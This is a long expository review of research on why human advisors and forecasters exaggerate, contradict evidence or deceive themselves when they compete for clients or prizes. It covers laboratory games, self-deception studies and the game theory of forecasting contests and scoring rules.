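Suppose the shopkeeper already relies on one consultant, and a rival wants to replace that consultant. Both have read the same documents, and both say the station has a 70% chance of opening on time. Their forecasts will prove equally accurate whatever happens, so the shopkeeper has no reason to switch. To win him over, the rival has to say something different. He risks little by doing so, because he doesn't have this client to lose. The current consultant would be happy to keep agreeing with the rival.

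Bayarri and Degroot (1989), in *Optimal Reporting of Predictions*, studied a general version of this problem, in which several experts give a decision maker their probabilities for some outcome. The decision maker starts with a weight for each expert and updates the weights after seeing the outcome. An expert who wants as much weight as possible may not report what he believes, and they worked out the only goals under which honesty is always best. Hertz, Palminteri and colleagues (2017), in *Neural computations underpinning the strategic management of influence in advice giving*, summarize the resulting strategy as sounding surer than the evidence warrants when an advisor has little influence, and less sure than it warrants when he has a lot.

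An advisor's incentive to exaggerate depends on how his weight turns into business. Suppose the client multiplies each advisor's weight by the probability he gave to the actual outcome, then rescales the weights so that they add up to one. An advisor who cares about the logarithm of his odds (his weight divided by everyone else's) does best by being honest, because the logarithm of the stated probability is a proper scoring rule. But if the client can hire only one of two advisors, an advisor earns the whole fee with a weight of 0.51 and nothing with a weight of 0.49. An advisor with a weight of 0.2 then gains from any gamble that might raise his weight above 0.5.

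### Two advisors and a hidden coin

Hertz and colleagues tested whether people behave this way. In their game, a client looks for a coin in a black urn or a white urn, with help from two advisors. On each trial, the client first chooses which advisor to follow. Both advisors see this choice, so they know whether the client will follow them before they say how sure they are. They then see a grid of black and white squares for half a second. The proportion of black squares is the probability that the coin is in the black urn. Each advisor answers on a ten-step scale, from certainly black to certainly white. Everyone sees both answers, and the client opens the urn that the chosen advisor favored.

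Three groups competed with a computer rival to advise a computer client: 58 people online, 29 in a laboratory and 32 in a brain scanner. The computer client gave more weight to advisors who were confident and right, and less to those who were confident and wrong. In a fourth group, people played every role, 32 as advisors and 16 as clients. Only the online participants could earn a bonus for being chosen often. The rest received fixed pay, so they had no financial reason to try to win the client.

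In the three groups that played against computers, advisors overstated the evidence by a very large amount on average (d = 1.56). They overstated it slightly more when the client was ignoring them (d = 0.28), so most of the overconfidence was present whether or not the client had chosen them.

The overall overconfidence is a larger effect than the difference between ignored and chosen trials, but it is less trustworthy. The researchers treated 1 on each side of the scale as roughly a coin toss and 5 as near certainty, so an 80% chance corresponds to about 3.4 if the steps are even. A participant who chose 4, thinking of "four out of five", would count as overconfident. The study also had no group without a rival, so it can't show that competition caused the overall overconfidence. The comparison between ignored and chosen trials avoids both problems because the same people used the same scale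 in both.

About a third of the participants (38) were instead more confident when the client had chosen them. Social rank theory predicts this pattern. It holds that people who feel low in a hierarchy behave submissively to avoid conflict or exclusion, so an advisor who loses the client should become more timid.

### Ahead of the rival but still ignored

The advisors also compared themselves with their rivals. To estimate how far ahead or behind each advisor thought they were, Hertz and colleagues scored every piece of advice by its confidence, positive if the advice was right and negative if it was wrong. An advisor who was right at confidence 4 while the rival was right at confidence 2 gained two points in that trial. The researchers then kept a running average of these differences, giving more weight to recent trials.

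Advisors were most overconfident when they were ahead on this measure and the client ignored them anyway. This looks more like people trying to correct a client who has underrated them than people with nothing to lose, who should exaggerate at least as much when they are behind.

This result also helps address a weakness in the design. To make the computer client switch advisors, the researchers sometimes weakened one advisor's evidence for several trials in a row by making the grids closer to half black and half white. That advisor was then more likely to lose the client and also more likely to overstate, because a nearly even grid leaves plenty of room to sound too sure and almost none to sound too cautious. The grids could therefore explain part of the difference between ignored and chosen trials. But an advisor with poor evidence would usually fall behind his rival too, and exaggeration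 peaked among advisors who were ahead.

In the live groups, exaggeration also peaked among advisors who were ahead but ignored (p = 0.03). Hertz and colleagues report a separate effect of being ignored when they pool all the participants, but not for the live groups alone. With only 32 live advisors, they could easily have missed a small effect. The evidence from real clients therefore supports the narrower claim that ignored advisors exaggerate more when they have been outperforming the rival.

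When the client switched to a participant, activity rose in the participant's ventral striatum, a brain region that responds to rewards. It fell when the client switched away. Participants received fixed pay, so the result fits the idea that people find influence rewarding in itself, although the same region responds to many other things.

### Why exaggeration may not be enough

Kurvers, Hertz and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic disinformation outperforms honesty in competition for social influence*, analyzed a similar game mathematically. Two advisors see the same evidence about whether a lottery will come up black or white. Each states a probability, and the client then updates each advisor's weight by the rule

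new weight of advisor i = wᵢcᵢ² / (w₁c₁² + w₂c₂²),

where w is the old weight and c is the probability that the advisor gave to the color that came up. In the next round, the client follows whoever has the higher weight. If both advisors state the same probability, the weights don't change, so an honest advisor can never take the client from an honest rival who sees the same evidence.

Suppose the chosen advisor has a weight of 0.8 and the ignored one 0.2. Black has a 60% chance, and the chosen advisor gives it 5/9, or about 56%. If the ignored advisor says "certainly white" and white comes up, his c is 1 and the chosen advisor's is 4/9. The ignored advisor's share of the new weight is 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 16/81), or about 0.56, so he wins the client. The table compares this with his other options.

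| Ignored advisor says | His weight if black comes up | His weight if white comes up | Chance of winning the client |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 60% black (honest) | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0% |
| Certainly black | 0.45 | 0 | 0% |
| Certainly white | 0 | 0.56 | 40% |

Exaggerating the evidence doesn't help the ignored advisor here. When black comes up, the chosen advisor also gets credit for having leaned toward black, and the ignored advisor is too far behind to overtake him. To get ahead, the ignored advisor has to back the less likely color and hope it comes up.

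If the gap is smaller, exaggeration can be enough to win the client. Suppose the weights are 0.6 and 0.4, and the chosen advisor honestly says black has a 60% chance. If the ignored advisor says 74% or more, he takes the client when black comes up, so he has a 60% chance of succeeding. If his weight were below about 0.26, even saying "certainly black" would fail against an honest rival, and he could win the client in a single round only by contradicting that rival. If it were below about 0.14, no forecast could win the client in a single round.

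This offers another explanation for Hertz and colleagues' main finding. An advisor who has recently outperformed the rival but still hasn't been chosen by the client is probably not far behind, the position in which plain overstatement helps. He could therefore be exaggerating strategically, because he feels overlooked, or for both reasons.

### What the chosen advisor should do

Unlike in the worked round, the ignored advisor in the actual game doesn't know what the chosen one will say, because they speak at the same time. Each also has a reason to be unpredictable. If the chosen advisor expected the ignored one to say "certainly white", he could lean slightly toward white himself and keep the client whatever happened.

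Kurvers and colleagues found a solution for the last round in which advice matters. The chosen advisor randomly states a 4/9 or 5/9 chance of black, while the ignored advisor randomly claims to be certain of black or certain of white. When black has a 60% chance, the ignored advisor says "certainly white" 60% of the time, so he contradicts the evidence more often than he exaggerates it. He wins the client only 24% of the time, but honesty would do no better and often worse.

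The theory predicts the ignored advisor's behavior more precisely than the chosen advisor's. In this last round, the ignored advisor has only one optimal strategy, while the chosen advisor has 15, some of which include extreme statements. Caution is therefore a good way for the chosen advisor to protect his lead in this game, but not the only one.

The result also depends on how the client updates. Without the squares in the formula, "certainly white" would have raised the ignored advisor's weight only to 0.36, which isn't enough to win the client. The formula also doesn't describe clients who hold a grudge. Under it, an advisor who gives the actual outcome a probability of zero drops to a weight of zero and can never recover, so an advisor with many rounds left has good reason to stop short of complete certainty.

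Some updating rules reward exaggeration even from an advisor who is not trying to overtake anyone. *Online Prediction with Selfish Experts* considers algorithms that combine experts' forecasts and reduce each expert's weight according to his error. *Online Prediction with Selfish Experts* (2017) shows that the way the algorithm measures error matters. Take an expert who believes that an event has a 60% chance and states a probability s. If the penalty is proportional to the distance between s and the outcome, his expected penalty is proportional to

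0.6(1 − s) + 0.4s = 0.6 − 0.2s,

which is lowest when he says 100%. A squared penalty, as in the Brier score, removes this temptation.

*No-Regret and Incentive-Compatible Online Learning* (2020) presents algorithms that give experts a reason to be honest and still predict almost as well as standard algorithms. *No-Regret Online Prediction with Strategic Experts* (Sadeghi and Fazel, 2023) extends the problem to choosing several experts at once. A shopkeeper choosing a consultant is unlikely to use such an algorithm.

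### Do real clients reward the contrarian?

Kurvers and colleagues then had people play the client. Over 20 rounds, participants chose between two programmed advisors, which each saw 75 balls from a rack of 100 and predicted the color of a ball drawn from the rack. One advisor always reported the evidence honestly. The other, which the researchers called strategic, did the same unless the participant had ignored it and no more than 75% of the balls it saw were the same color. In that case, it named the less common color, with a confidence of 2, 3 or 4 out of 5.

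This dishonesty differs from the overconfidence in the weight-guessing market. An advisor who reports a 60% chance of black as 90% still points the client toward the likelier color. The strategic advisor pointed toward the less likely color, with only moderate confidence. Its success is evidence that misreporting can win clients, but not that sounding very sure does.

The researchers ran a pilot with 28 people and then six preregistered experiments with 802. They mainly tested whether participants became more likely to choose the strategic advisor over the rounds. The table gives the results for the weakest evidence, where 15 of the 20 racks held equal numbers of black and white balls.

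| Preregistered experiment | Who chose the advisor | Coefficient per round | 95% interval |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| 1: online, paid for wins | 40 individuals | 0.10 | 0.07 to 0.14 |
| 2: online, flat pay | 35 individuals | 0.04 | 0.01 to 0.07 |
| 3: online, paid for wins | 45 individuals | 0.01 | −0.01 to 0.04 |
| 4: laboratory | 60 individuals | 0.09 | 0.06 to 0.11 |
| 4: laboratory | 30 groups, by majority vote | 0.06 | 0.03 to 0.09 |
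| 5: online | 50 individuals | 0.10 | 0.08 to 0.13 |
| 5: online | 25 groups, by majority vote | 0.10 | 0.07 to 0.14 |
| 6: laboratory | 50 pairs, after discussion | 0.05 | 0.03 to 0.07 |

On the logistic scale that such models normally use, a coefficient of 0.10 means that a typical client who starts with a 50% chance of choosing the strategic advisor has about an 87% chance by round 20. A coefficient of 0.05 means about 72%. The strategic advisor still won when people discussed the choice in pairs.

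The size of the effect is uncertain. The third experiment repeated the weakest-evidence condition of the first and found almost no effect, and the two intervals don't overlap. In the first experiment, the effect was also much smaller when the evidence was better: 0.03 for racks with 60 balls of one color, 0.06 for 70 and 0.03 for 80. With 80, the strategic advisor had almost no opportunity to contradict the evidence and was in effect a second honest advisor. The 0.03 there suggests how large a difference can arise by chance. In the first two experiments, Kurvers and colleagues also kept some participants whom they had planned to exclude for never trying both advisors. More of these people had stuck with the strategic advisor than with the honest one.

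Still, the strategic advisor did well in most of the experiments, partly because of how participants switched. With weak evidence, they were most likely to change advisors after a loss in which the ignored advisor had named the other color. Such losses were common while they followed the honest advisor. Once they moved to the strategic advisor, it gave honest advice too, and the two advisors mostly agreed, so participants had much less reason to switch back after a loss.

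The participants lost nothing by switching advisors. The strategic advisor misled them only when they were not following its advice, and when a rack was evenly split, nobody could predict the color better than chance. So the experiments show that an advisor can gain influence without deserving it, but not how much this harms clients. A shopkeeper who drops a knowledgeable consultant for one who made a lucky guess could end up with worse advice.

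Kurvers and colleagues acknowledge that people playing the advisor in earlier experiments used a milder version of this strategy. When clients ignored them, these advisors exaggerated the evidence instead of contradicting it. They may have disliked telling an outright lie or worried about their reputation. Exaggeration is also easier to defend, since a consultant who said 95% instead of 70% can at least point to the documents.

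### Advisors who would rather blend in

Some people may not want to stand out. Six months after the game, Hertz and colleagues sent their participants a questionnaire about fear of negative evaluation, and 69 replied. The more fearful participants were more likely to sound cautious when ignored and confident when chosen, but the correlation was weak (r = 0.25), so fear accounted for about 6% of the variation between people in this tendency.

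*Blend in or stand out* (Zaatri, Aderka and Hertz, 2022) followed this up with 331 online participants, who completed a broader questionnaire on social anxiety and played a similar game with a computer client and rival. In the first experiment, 65 people played the standard version. They again overstated the evidence more when the client ignored them than when it chose them, and the difference was smaller among the more socially anxious. Pay was fixed, so nobody earned more by being chosen.

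Zaatri and colleagues tested whether socially anxious participants had simply paid less attention to the client and the rival. They had 74 people give their advice before seeing the rival's on half the trials and after seeing it on the other half. Seeing the rival's advice first brought the more anxious participants closer to it, compared with the less anxious ones. The more anxious participants seem to have paid attention to the rival but tried to match him instead of beating him.

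In another version of the game, with 70 people, each advisor saw only part of the rack, and participants could tell how much of it the rival had seen. Participants became less confident when the rival had seen more, and the more anxious ones lost more confidence. This caution might help the client if the rival really does know more. In this game, though, the two parts of the rack had similar proportions of black and white, so both suggested much the same answer.

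The researchers also had 63 participants face a rival who was always very confident and another 59 face one who was always hesitant. Participants at all levels of anxiety tended to match the overconfident rival's confidence, as they had with the well-calibrated rival in the first experiment. Only the more anxious participants lowered their confidence to match the hesitant rival. These were separate groups facing a computer program, so the comparison is less direct than following the same advisors as their rivals change. But if real advisors react the same way, one who exaggerates will raise his competitors' confidence, while a cautious one will lower it only in those who are anxious about standing out.

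## Do competing advisors misstate their certainty or come to believe it?

The consultant who told the shopkeeper 95% may have been bluffing or may have believed it. Van Zant attributed advisors' overconfidence to deliberate self-promotion, or bluffing. The psychologist William von Hippel and the evolutionary biologist Robert Trivers offer a rival account.

*The evolution and psychology of self-deception* (von Hippel and Trivers, 2011) argues that people evolved to deceive themselves because it helps them deceive others. Someone who knows he is lying may give himself away, and believing his own claim removes that risk. It also spares him the mental effort of keeping the truth and the story apart, and others may punish him less if the claim turns out to be false. On this view, an advisor gains by believing more than the evidence supports.

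The two accounts predict different things about what an advisor will say in private when he is paid for accuracy. Suppose both railway consultants told the shopkeeper 95%, and a researcher then asks each for a confidential forecast under the payment formula described earlier. A consultant who was bluffing and believes 70% earns the most on average by saying 70%, so he drops the exaggeration. A consultant who has come to believe 95% expects about $1.91 from saying 95% and $1.78 from saying 70%, so he repeats the number he gave the shopkeeper.

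Researchers can't tell from public statements alone whether advisors are misstating their certainty or believe what they say. Charness, Rustichini and van de Ven (2013), in *Self-Confidence and Strategic Behavior*, proposed that strategic concerns, perhaps unconscious ones, lead people to be over- or underconfident. Their participants made public claims about their own ability in order to deter others from competing with them. But the researchers measured private beliefs in only one condition, so in the others they could not tell whether participants believed their claims.

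### Confidence before an interview

Schwardmann and van der Weele (2017), in *Deception and Self-Deception*, measured private beliefs before anyone had made a public claim. They gave 288 people in Munich an intelligence test and put them in anonymous groups of four. Half of them, called contestants, then learned they would have short face-to-face interviews with "employers". A contestant could earn €15 by convincing an employer that he had been among the top two in his group. The other half, the control group, did not yet know about the interviews.

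Everyone then privately stated their chance of being in the top two, and the computer drew a probability at random. If the drawn probability was higher than the participant's number, he played a lottery with that probability of winning €3. Otherwise, he won €3 if he was in the top two. Exaggerating could only hurt him. If he believed his chance was 60% but said 80%, and the computer drew 70%, he would give up a 70% chance of the prize for what he believed was a 60% chance.

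Contestants put their chances of being in the top two at 62.0% on average, and the control group put theirs at 57.8%. Exactly half of the participants were in the top two, so both groups were overconfident. The prospect of the interviews accounted for about a third of the contestants' overconfidence. The difference between the groups was only just statistically significant (p = 0.049), but a follow-up with 400 people found a larger one, 60.8% against 54.4% (p = 0.006).

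To test whether sincere confidence persuades, the researchers needed some contestants to be more confident than others by chance. Before the interviews, they showed each contestant a ball from a virtual urn. A black ball meant good news and a red ball bad news, and the news was right three times in four. Two contestants who had both missed the top two could therefore see different colors. In the interview, each contestant could say only one sentence, stating his percentage chance of being in the top two, so he couldn't tell the employer about the ball. The employers, who came from the control group, earned more for accurate judgments.

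In the main version of the interviews, the good news raised employers' estimates by 5.7 percentage points among contestants with the same true result. Schwardmann and van der Weele calculated that each extra point of private confidence added 0.32 points to the employer's estimate, with an uncertainty range of about 0.07 to 0.57. When they held the contestant's stated percentage constant, the effect was still 0.29. Employers therefore seem to have responded to how contestants spoke or looked as well as to the percentage they stated, as the self-deception account predicts.

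However, most contestants also bluffed, and in this experiment people exaggerated to others far more than they fooled themselves. The researchers' estimates imply that contestants told employers about 74% on average, although after seeing the ball they privately believed 58%. Their public claims were 24 points too high, and about 15 of those points were bluff. The control group's private average after the ball was 55%, so about five points were overconfidence that people had without expecting an interview. The remaining three or four points came from expecting one, though by this stage that difference could have been due to chance.

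The follow-up also tried to test directly whether self-deception helped people in interviews. One group of 100 contestants learned about the interviews before stating their beliefs, and another 100 learned afterwards. The first group did no better. By the end of the interviews, the difference in confidence between the groups had almost disappeared, perhaps because the second group became more confident once they knew about the interviews. The evidence that private confidence helps therefore comes from the randomly colored balls, and nobody has shown that self-deception itself helped in these interviews.

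### Does the belief outlast the sales pitch?

In *Strategically delusional*, Soldà, Ke and colleagues (2019) varied the order of two tasks that participants did after a general-knowledge test. One task paid them for accurately estimating their score, and the other paid them for an essay convincing reviewers that they had done well. Half wrote the essay first, and nobody knew what the second task was until they had finished the first. Someone who had only been bluffing in the essay could then give an honest estimate in the accuracy task.

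Those who wrote the essay first gave higher estimates even after their reason for believing them was gone, although the two groups had done about equally well on the test. In a later comparison of such studies, the difference in the online experiment was small, at 0.65 questions on a 31-question scale, or about a tenth of a standard deviation.

Some participants could choose ten of their answers to check before starting either task. Soldà and colleagues found that people who were about to write the essay chose answers that gave them better news. This suggests one way people can become overconfident without lying to themselves. A consultant preparing a pitch might reread the contractor's favorable progress reports and skip the page on planning disputes. When someone later pays him for an honest forecast, he bases it on what he has read.

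### Debaters who persuade themselves

Experienced persuaders do this too. *Self-Persuasion* (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2021) studied 473 competitors at four international debating tournaments. The organizers randomly assigned debaters to argue for or against a motion, so any later difference in belief between the sides must have come from the assignment. Debaters had 15 minutes to prepare, then answered a private survey just before speaking. Their chance of winning a cash prize was one minus their Brier score on the question.

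One motion was to regret the introduction of free movement in the European Union. Debaters estimated the probability that more than 35% of British respondents to a 2018 poll saw more disadvantages than advantages for their country in the Schengen Area, Europe's zone of passport-free travel. If true, this would help the side arguing for the motion. Across all the motions, debaters arguing for the motion gave helpful statements like this a probability 7.2 percentage points higher than their opponents did.

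They were also 5.9 points more confident that their side would win most of the other debates on the same motion. That question excluded their own debate, so the gap reflects confidence in their assigned case rather than in their own speaking. Hearing the other side for an hour did not remove either gap. At the two online tournaments, most of the gap in factual beliefs remained the next day.

Debaters with more experience than average shifted their factual beliefs less than half as much as the others, but they became just as confident in their side's case. The tournament judges predicted a gap in factual beliefs of 10.5 points at the online events, and the actual gap was 7.8. Speakers come to believe their own arguments even though the debating community evidently knows that this happens.

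These shifts are not necessarily overconfidence. A debater who moves from 40% to 47% on a statement that helps his side has become less certain that it is false, and may be better calibrated. The experiment shows that a persuader's sincere beliefs move toward what he has to argue. But advisors in a market are often rewarded for certainty itself, and no one assigned these debaters to sound certain.

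The debates also suggest a third explanation, in which self-persuasion serves no purpose. On average, debaters thought of almost one more argument for their own side than for the other. Schwardmann and colleagues estimate that this imbalance accounted for 44% of the shift in confidence and 14% of the shift in factual beliefs. People who spend 15 minutes looking for reasons on one side may forget to allow for how one-sided their search was. Debaters whose earlier beliefs suited their assigned side scored slightly higher with the judges, which hints that believing one's own side helps to persuade others, but the result could be chance. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot tell whether the self-persuasion was strategic or a by-product of preparing an argument.

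### Mistaking a rival's retreat for a victory

Competition can also make people overconfident through what they learn from it. *Strategic Competition and Self-Confidence* found that overconfidence persisted only when players could scare off competitors by overstating their ability. It also measured players' confidence after the interaction. Players who won because nobody challenged them became more confident, as if they had beaten someone. Those who stayed out of the competition did not revise their confidence.

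Suppose two consultants each think they have a 50% chance of being the better forecaster, and the better one would win a real contest 75% of the time. After the contest, the winner should put his chance of being better at 75% and the loser should put his at 25%, which still averages 50%. Now suppose one boasts and the other withdraws because of it. Neither has learned anything about who is better, so both should stay at 50%. If the boaster treats the withdrawal as a win, he goes up to 75% while his rival stays at 50%. Their beliefs then average 62.5%, when they should average 50% because only one of them can be the better forecaster.

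In this example, the boaster may have been bluffing at first and become sincere later, so the two accounts can describe the same advisor at different times. The experiment also found that players who received inflated claims became more confident in their own ability. Zaatri and colleagues' participants similarly matched an overconfident rival in what they told a client, while the players in this experiment changed how they rated themselves.

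### How far a private answer can be trusted

Paying people for accurate private reports is the best available way to separate bluffing from belief, but small payments give them little reason to be careful. In the Munich experiment, a participant who overstated his chances by four percentage points lost about a quarter of a cent on average. Someone who already planned to claim 80% in the interview might therefore slightly inflate his private report to avoid looking like a liar to the experimenter.

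Schwardmann and van der Weele checked for this by asking contestants about their chances again after the interviews, this time without paying for accuracy. About a quarter repeated the number they had last told an employer, but the prospect of an interview had not affected their confidence noticeably more than other contestants'. It had a larger effect on participants who thought that confidence helped in interviews, which fits the self-deception account, though the difference was only marginally significant.

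The debating study addressed the problem of small payments by randomly setting the prize at €5 or €50 in its online tournaments. If debaters had been knowingly misreporting their beliefs, the larger prize should have made them more honest. It did not reduce the shift in factual beliefs, although the test was too imprecise to rule out a large effect. The shift in confidence was 5 points with the larger prize and 9 with the smaller one, but that difference could have been chance. The results are therefore evidence against knowing misreporting, but they do not rule it out.

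A four-point rise in average private confidence could also mean either that everyone became a little more confident, or that one contestant in five rose by 20 points while the others only bluffed and their private confidence stayed the same. Private reports show what people believe when asked, but not whether they also hold a more accurate belief, which a strict definition of self-deception would require. Schwardmann and van der Weele use the term as a metaphor, and accept that people may simply fail to take in bad news about themselves.

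These private reports also don't isolate the effect of having rivals. The Munich contestants competed with each other for the employer's favor, but the control group expected no interview at all, so the rise in confidence could have come from the prospect of persuading someone, with or without competitors. The contestants were also judging their own test results, and people may find it easier to deceive themselves about those than about the opening date of a station.

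Asking again helps a client only if the advisor is misstating his certainty and doesn't believe what he claims. The shopkeeper can settle the fee, then offer the consultant a bonus for accuracy and ask again how sure he is. A bluffer no longer has a reason to exaggerate and says 70%, while a consultant who has persuaded himself repeats 95% and expects to collect the bonus. In the Munich interviews, asking privately with money at stake lowered the average claim from about 74% to 58%. The remaining eight points of overconfidence were apparently sincere, so honesty alone could not have corrected them.

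## When does a contest reward forecasters for exaggerating?

Advisors exaggerate to clients partly because clients take confidence as a sign of knowledge. A forecasting contest can reward exaggeration even when nobody makes that mistake. The organizers compare every forecast with the outcome and give the prize to whoever came closest. To win, a forecaster only has to come closer than her rivals, and the forecast most likely to do that is often different from the one she believes.

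Suppose three forecasters all know that the chance of rain tomorrow is 60%. The forecaster with the best Brier score wins a single prize, with ties broken at random. If all three say 60%, each wins a third of the time. If one of them says 61% instead, she wins whenever it rains, which is 60% of the time, and she would win just as often by saying 75% or 100%. Saying 61% worsens her expected Brier score by only 0.0001. Even saying 59% would win more often than the honest forecast, because she would win the 40% of the time that it stays dry.

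The two rivals now share the prize on dry days, so each wins 20% of the time. Either can do better by saying 62%, and the reports climb toward 100%, as the competing consultants' forecasts did. But the three can't all stay there, because each would again win a third of the time, and any one of them could raise that to 40% by dropping to 99% and winning on dry days. The outcome is stable when two forecasters say 100% and the third says 0%. The first two then win 30% of the time each, the third wins 40%, and none of them can gain by changing only her own forecast. If they can't work out in advance who will take which side, another stable outcome is for each to choose at random, saying 100% four times in five and 0% otherwise. All three still believe the chance of rain is 60%, but anyone who scored their reports would think they were wildly overconfident.

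Rivals with different beliefs face the same temptation. In *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021) describe a forecaster who thinks an event has an 80% chance of happening and a rival who thinks it has a 90% chance. If both report honestly, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, which she thinks has a 20% chance. If she reports more than 90%, she wins if it happens, which she thinks has an 80% chance. Caring about accuracy as well as winning doesn't necessarily remove the temptation. In *Probability elicitation, scoring rules, and competition among forecasters*, Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007) modeled forecasters who are paid under a proper scoring rule but also want to beat a rival, and found that they should typically still push their probabilities toward 0 or 1.

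Some contestants exaggerate deliberately. In 2017 Andrew Landgraf won a competition, run by the data-science company Kaggle, to predict an American college basketball tournament. According to Witkowski and colleagues, he estimated each team's chances, modeled what his competitors would submit, and then searched for the entry most likely to finish in the top five. In *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, Sempere and Lawsen (2021) point out that tournaments on the forecasting website Metaculus create the same incentive by paying only the top few places.

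### Forecasting a number

Economists and stock analysts usually forecast a number, such as next year's growth, so they can't exaggerate by moving toward 0% or 100%. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006), in *The strategy of professional forecasting*, worked out what they can do instead. In their model, everyone starts with the same public expectation μ, and each forecaster also receives a private signal s. The public expectation has precision ν and the signal has precision τ, where precision is one divided by the variance. All the uncertainty follows the normal bell curve. The honest forecast is the average of the two pieces of information, weighted by their precision:

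h = (τs + νμ) / (τ + ν).

Now suppose that a very large number of forecasters compete, and those closest to the outcome share a prize. In equilibrium each forecasts

c = Cs + (1 − C)μ, where C = (√(τ² + 4ντ) − τ) / 2ν.

Contestants rely too much on their private signals because the weight they give them, C, is always larger than the honest weight τ/(τ + ν). If the public expects growth of 2%, a forecaster's signal points to 4%, and the two are equally precise, she expects 3% but forecasts about 3.24% in the contest.

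She does so because the honest forecast is at the peak of her bell curve, where a small move in either direction barely changes her chance of being right. But her rivals' forecasts cluster around 2%, so each step away from 2% leaves fewer people to share the prize with. If her rivals were all honest, she would do best to give no weight to the public expectation and forecast 4%. When they exaggerate too, their forecasts are less clustered around 2%, so she has less reason to move away from it. Her rivals' responses therefore limit the exaggeration in this contest, whereas in the rain contest they drove it to the extremes.

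The less precise their private signal is, the more contestants exaggerate its weight in proportion to the weight an honest forecaster would give it. If the signal is a quarter as precise as the public expectation, an honest forecaster gives it a weight of 0.20 and a contestant gives it 0.39.

### Forecasting to look well informed

Ottaviani and Sørensen contrast the contest with a model that has no prize, in which forecasters want a reputation for having good private information. Employers and clients (the "market" in the model) see the forecast and later the outcome, and use both to judge how good the forecaster's information was.

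Suppose the market believes that forecasters are honest. If the forecaster with the 4% signal says 3%, the market can infer her signal. She expects growth of 3%, so she expects a 4% signal to look a point too high. She would seem better informed if the market thought her signal had been 3%. To give that impression, she says 2.5%, as an honest forecaster with a 3% signal would. The table compares the three forecasts, with the last column calculated from the model's assumptions.

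| Forecaster's aim | Weight on private signal | Forecast | Average squared error (honest = 1) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Be as accurate as possible | 0.50 | 3.00% | 1.00 |
| Win a contest with many rivals | 0.62 | 3.24% | 1.06 |
| Look well informed to a trusting market | 0.25 | 2.50% | 1.25 |

Shading toward the consensus works only while the market takes forecasts at face value. Ottaviani and Sørensen show that once the market understands the incentive, forecasters can no longer convey everything they know. In one equilibrium, their forecasts are vague rather than biased toward the consensus, because they reveal only whether a forecaster's signal was above or below the public expectation. If the public expectation has a standard deviation of one percentage point, the market treats "above" as a forecast of about 2.56%, whether the signal was 2.1% or 4%.

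Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani tested this kind of model in the laboratory in *Looking into Crystal Balls*. They found that people trying to look well informed reported more truthfully when the outcome was more uncertain. This fits the theory, because a forecaster has less reason to follow the public expectation when it predicts the outcome poorly.

The pull toward the consensus depends on how the market judges forecasters. A forecaster does best by being honest if the market judges her only by the size of her errors. If forecasters privately know how good they are, concern for their reputation can even make them exaggerate. Well-informed people have more reason to depart from the public expectation, so departing from it makes a forecaster look well informed. Similarly, Palmeira and Heath's participants took varying confidence as a sign that an advisor was an expert.

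Reputation can also lead an expert to contradict a weaker rival. In *Garbling an evaluation to retain an advantage* (Andina-Díaz and García-Martínez, 2025), two experts advise a client who already thinks one of them is probably better. If the client is unlikely to learn the truth, the favored expert may recommend the opposite of what her own signal suggests. She gains little from being right, and the disagreement makes it harder for the weaker expert to improve his standing. In Kurvers and colleagues' game, by contrast, the client always saw the outcome, and the trailing advisor gained from contradicting the evidence. Andina-Díaz and García-Martínez find that honesty remains an equilibrium when the experts start with similar reputations. They support their theoretical argument with historical anecdotes rather than an experiment.

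### An extreme forecast is not a claim to certainty

Contests that ask for probabilities can make forecasters express overconfidence. The rain forecaster who says 100% has overstated her certainty, because the probability she reports is a statement of confidence. Contests that ask for quantities can instead make forecasters give outlying forecasts. The forecast of 3.24% is further from the consensus than the forecaster's belief, but it is not overprecise, because she has not said how sure she is. She may be well calibrated privately, and she could add an honest 80% interval to her forecast.

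Overprecision can also produce outlying forecasts without any contest. If the forecaster thought her signal was 1.62 times as precise as it is, she would give it a weight of 0.62 and honestly forecast 3.24%. As with advisors' claims to clients, the forecast alone doesn't show whether she believes it.

Although exaggeration makes each forecaster less accurate, it can make their average more accurate. Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Pfeifer (2013), in *The Wisdom of Competitive Crowds*, analyzed a contest in which each forecaster has one shared and one private piece of information, and found that the average of the exaggerated forecasts is more accurate than the average of the honest ones. Each honest forecaster adjusts her forecast toward the public expectation, which makes her own forecast more accurate. Averaging thousands of such forecasts cancels out the errors in the private signals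 but doesn't remove that adjustment. If growth turns out to be 4% in the example above, the average honest forecast is 3% and the average contest forecast is 3.24%. Over many such years, exaggeration would reduce the average forecast's squared error by about 42%, while raising each individual's by 6%.

This is a weak argument for winner-take-all contests, because an organizer can correct for the shared lean when combining honest forecasts. Witkowski and colleagues note that the best methods of combining forecasts consistently beat a simple average and can take advantage of truthful reports.

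### Does honesty return when there are many questions?

Long contests don't always reward honesty, though many people have assumed they do because luck matters less over a hundred questions than over one. Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues (2024) gave a counterexample in *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions*. One forecaster knows the exact probability of every event, and her rivals, who know nothing, honestly say 50% each time. The expert does better by moving halfway toward her rivals, so if she knows that an outcome has a 90% chance, she should say 70%.

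Suppose an expert's rivals always say 50%. If she honestly says 90%, she wins only if the likelier outcome occurs on more than 70% of the questions. If she hedges by saying 70%, she wins if it occurs on more than 60% of them. Over ten questions, she wins outright 93% of the time if she is honest and 99% of the time if she hedges. Hedging makes her average score worse, but her score varies less, and she was so far ahead that only an unlucky run could beat her. Monroe and colleagues compare her to a sports team that slows the game down to protect its lead. They prove that the incentive to hedge persists however many questions the contest has.

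Weaker forecasters have the opposite incentive. Their honest scores would almost always be too low to win, so they need scores that vary more, even if the average gets worse. Monroe and colleagues worked this out fully for a single event. Rivals who know nothing pick 0% or 100% at random, and the expert claims certainty in the more likely outcome. With one rival and a 90% chance of that outcome, the expert wins 70% of the time and the rival 30%. If both were honest, the rival would win only 10% of the time. For contests with many questions, it is still a conjecture that weak forecasters go to extremes while the best one hedges.

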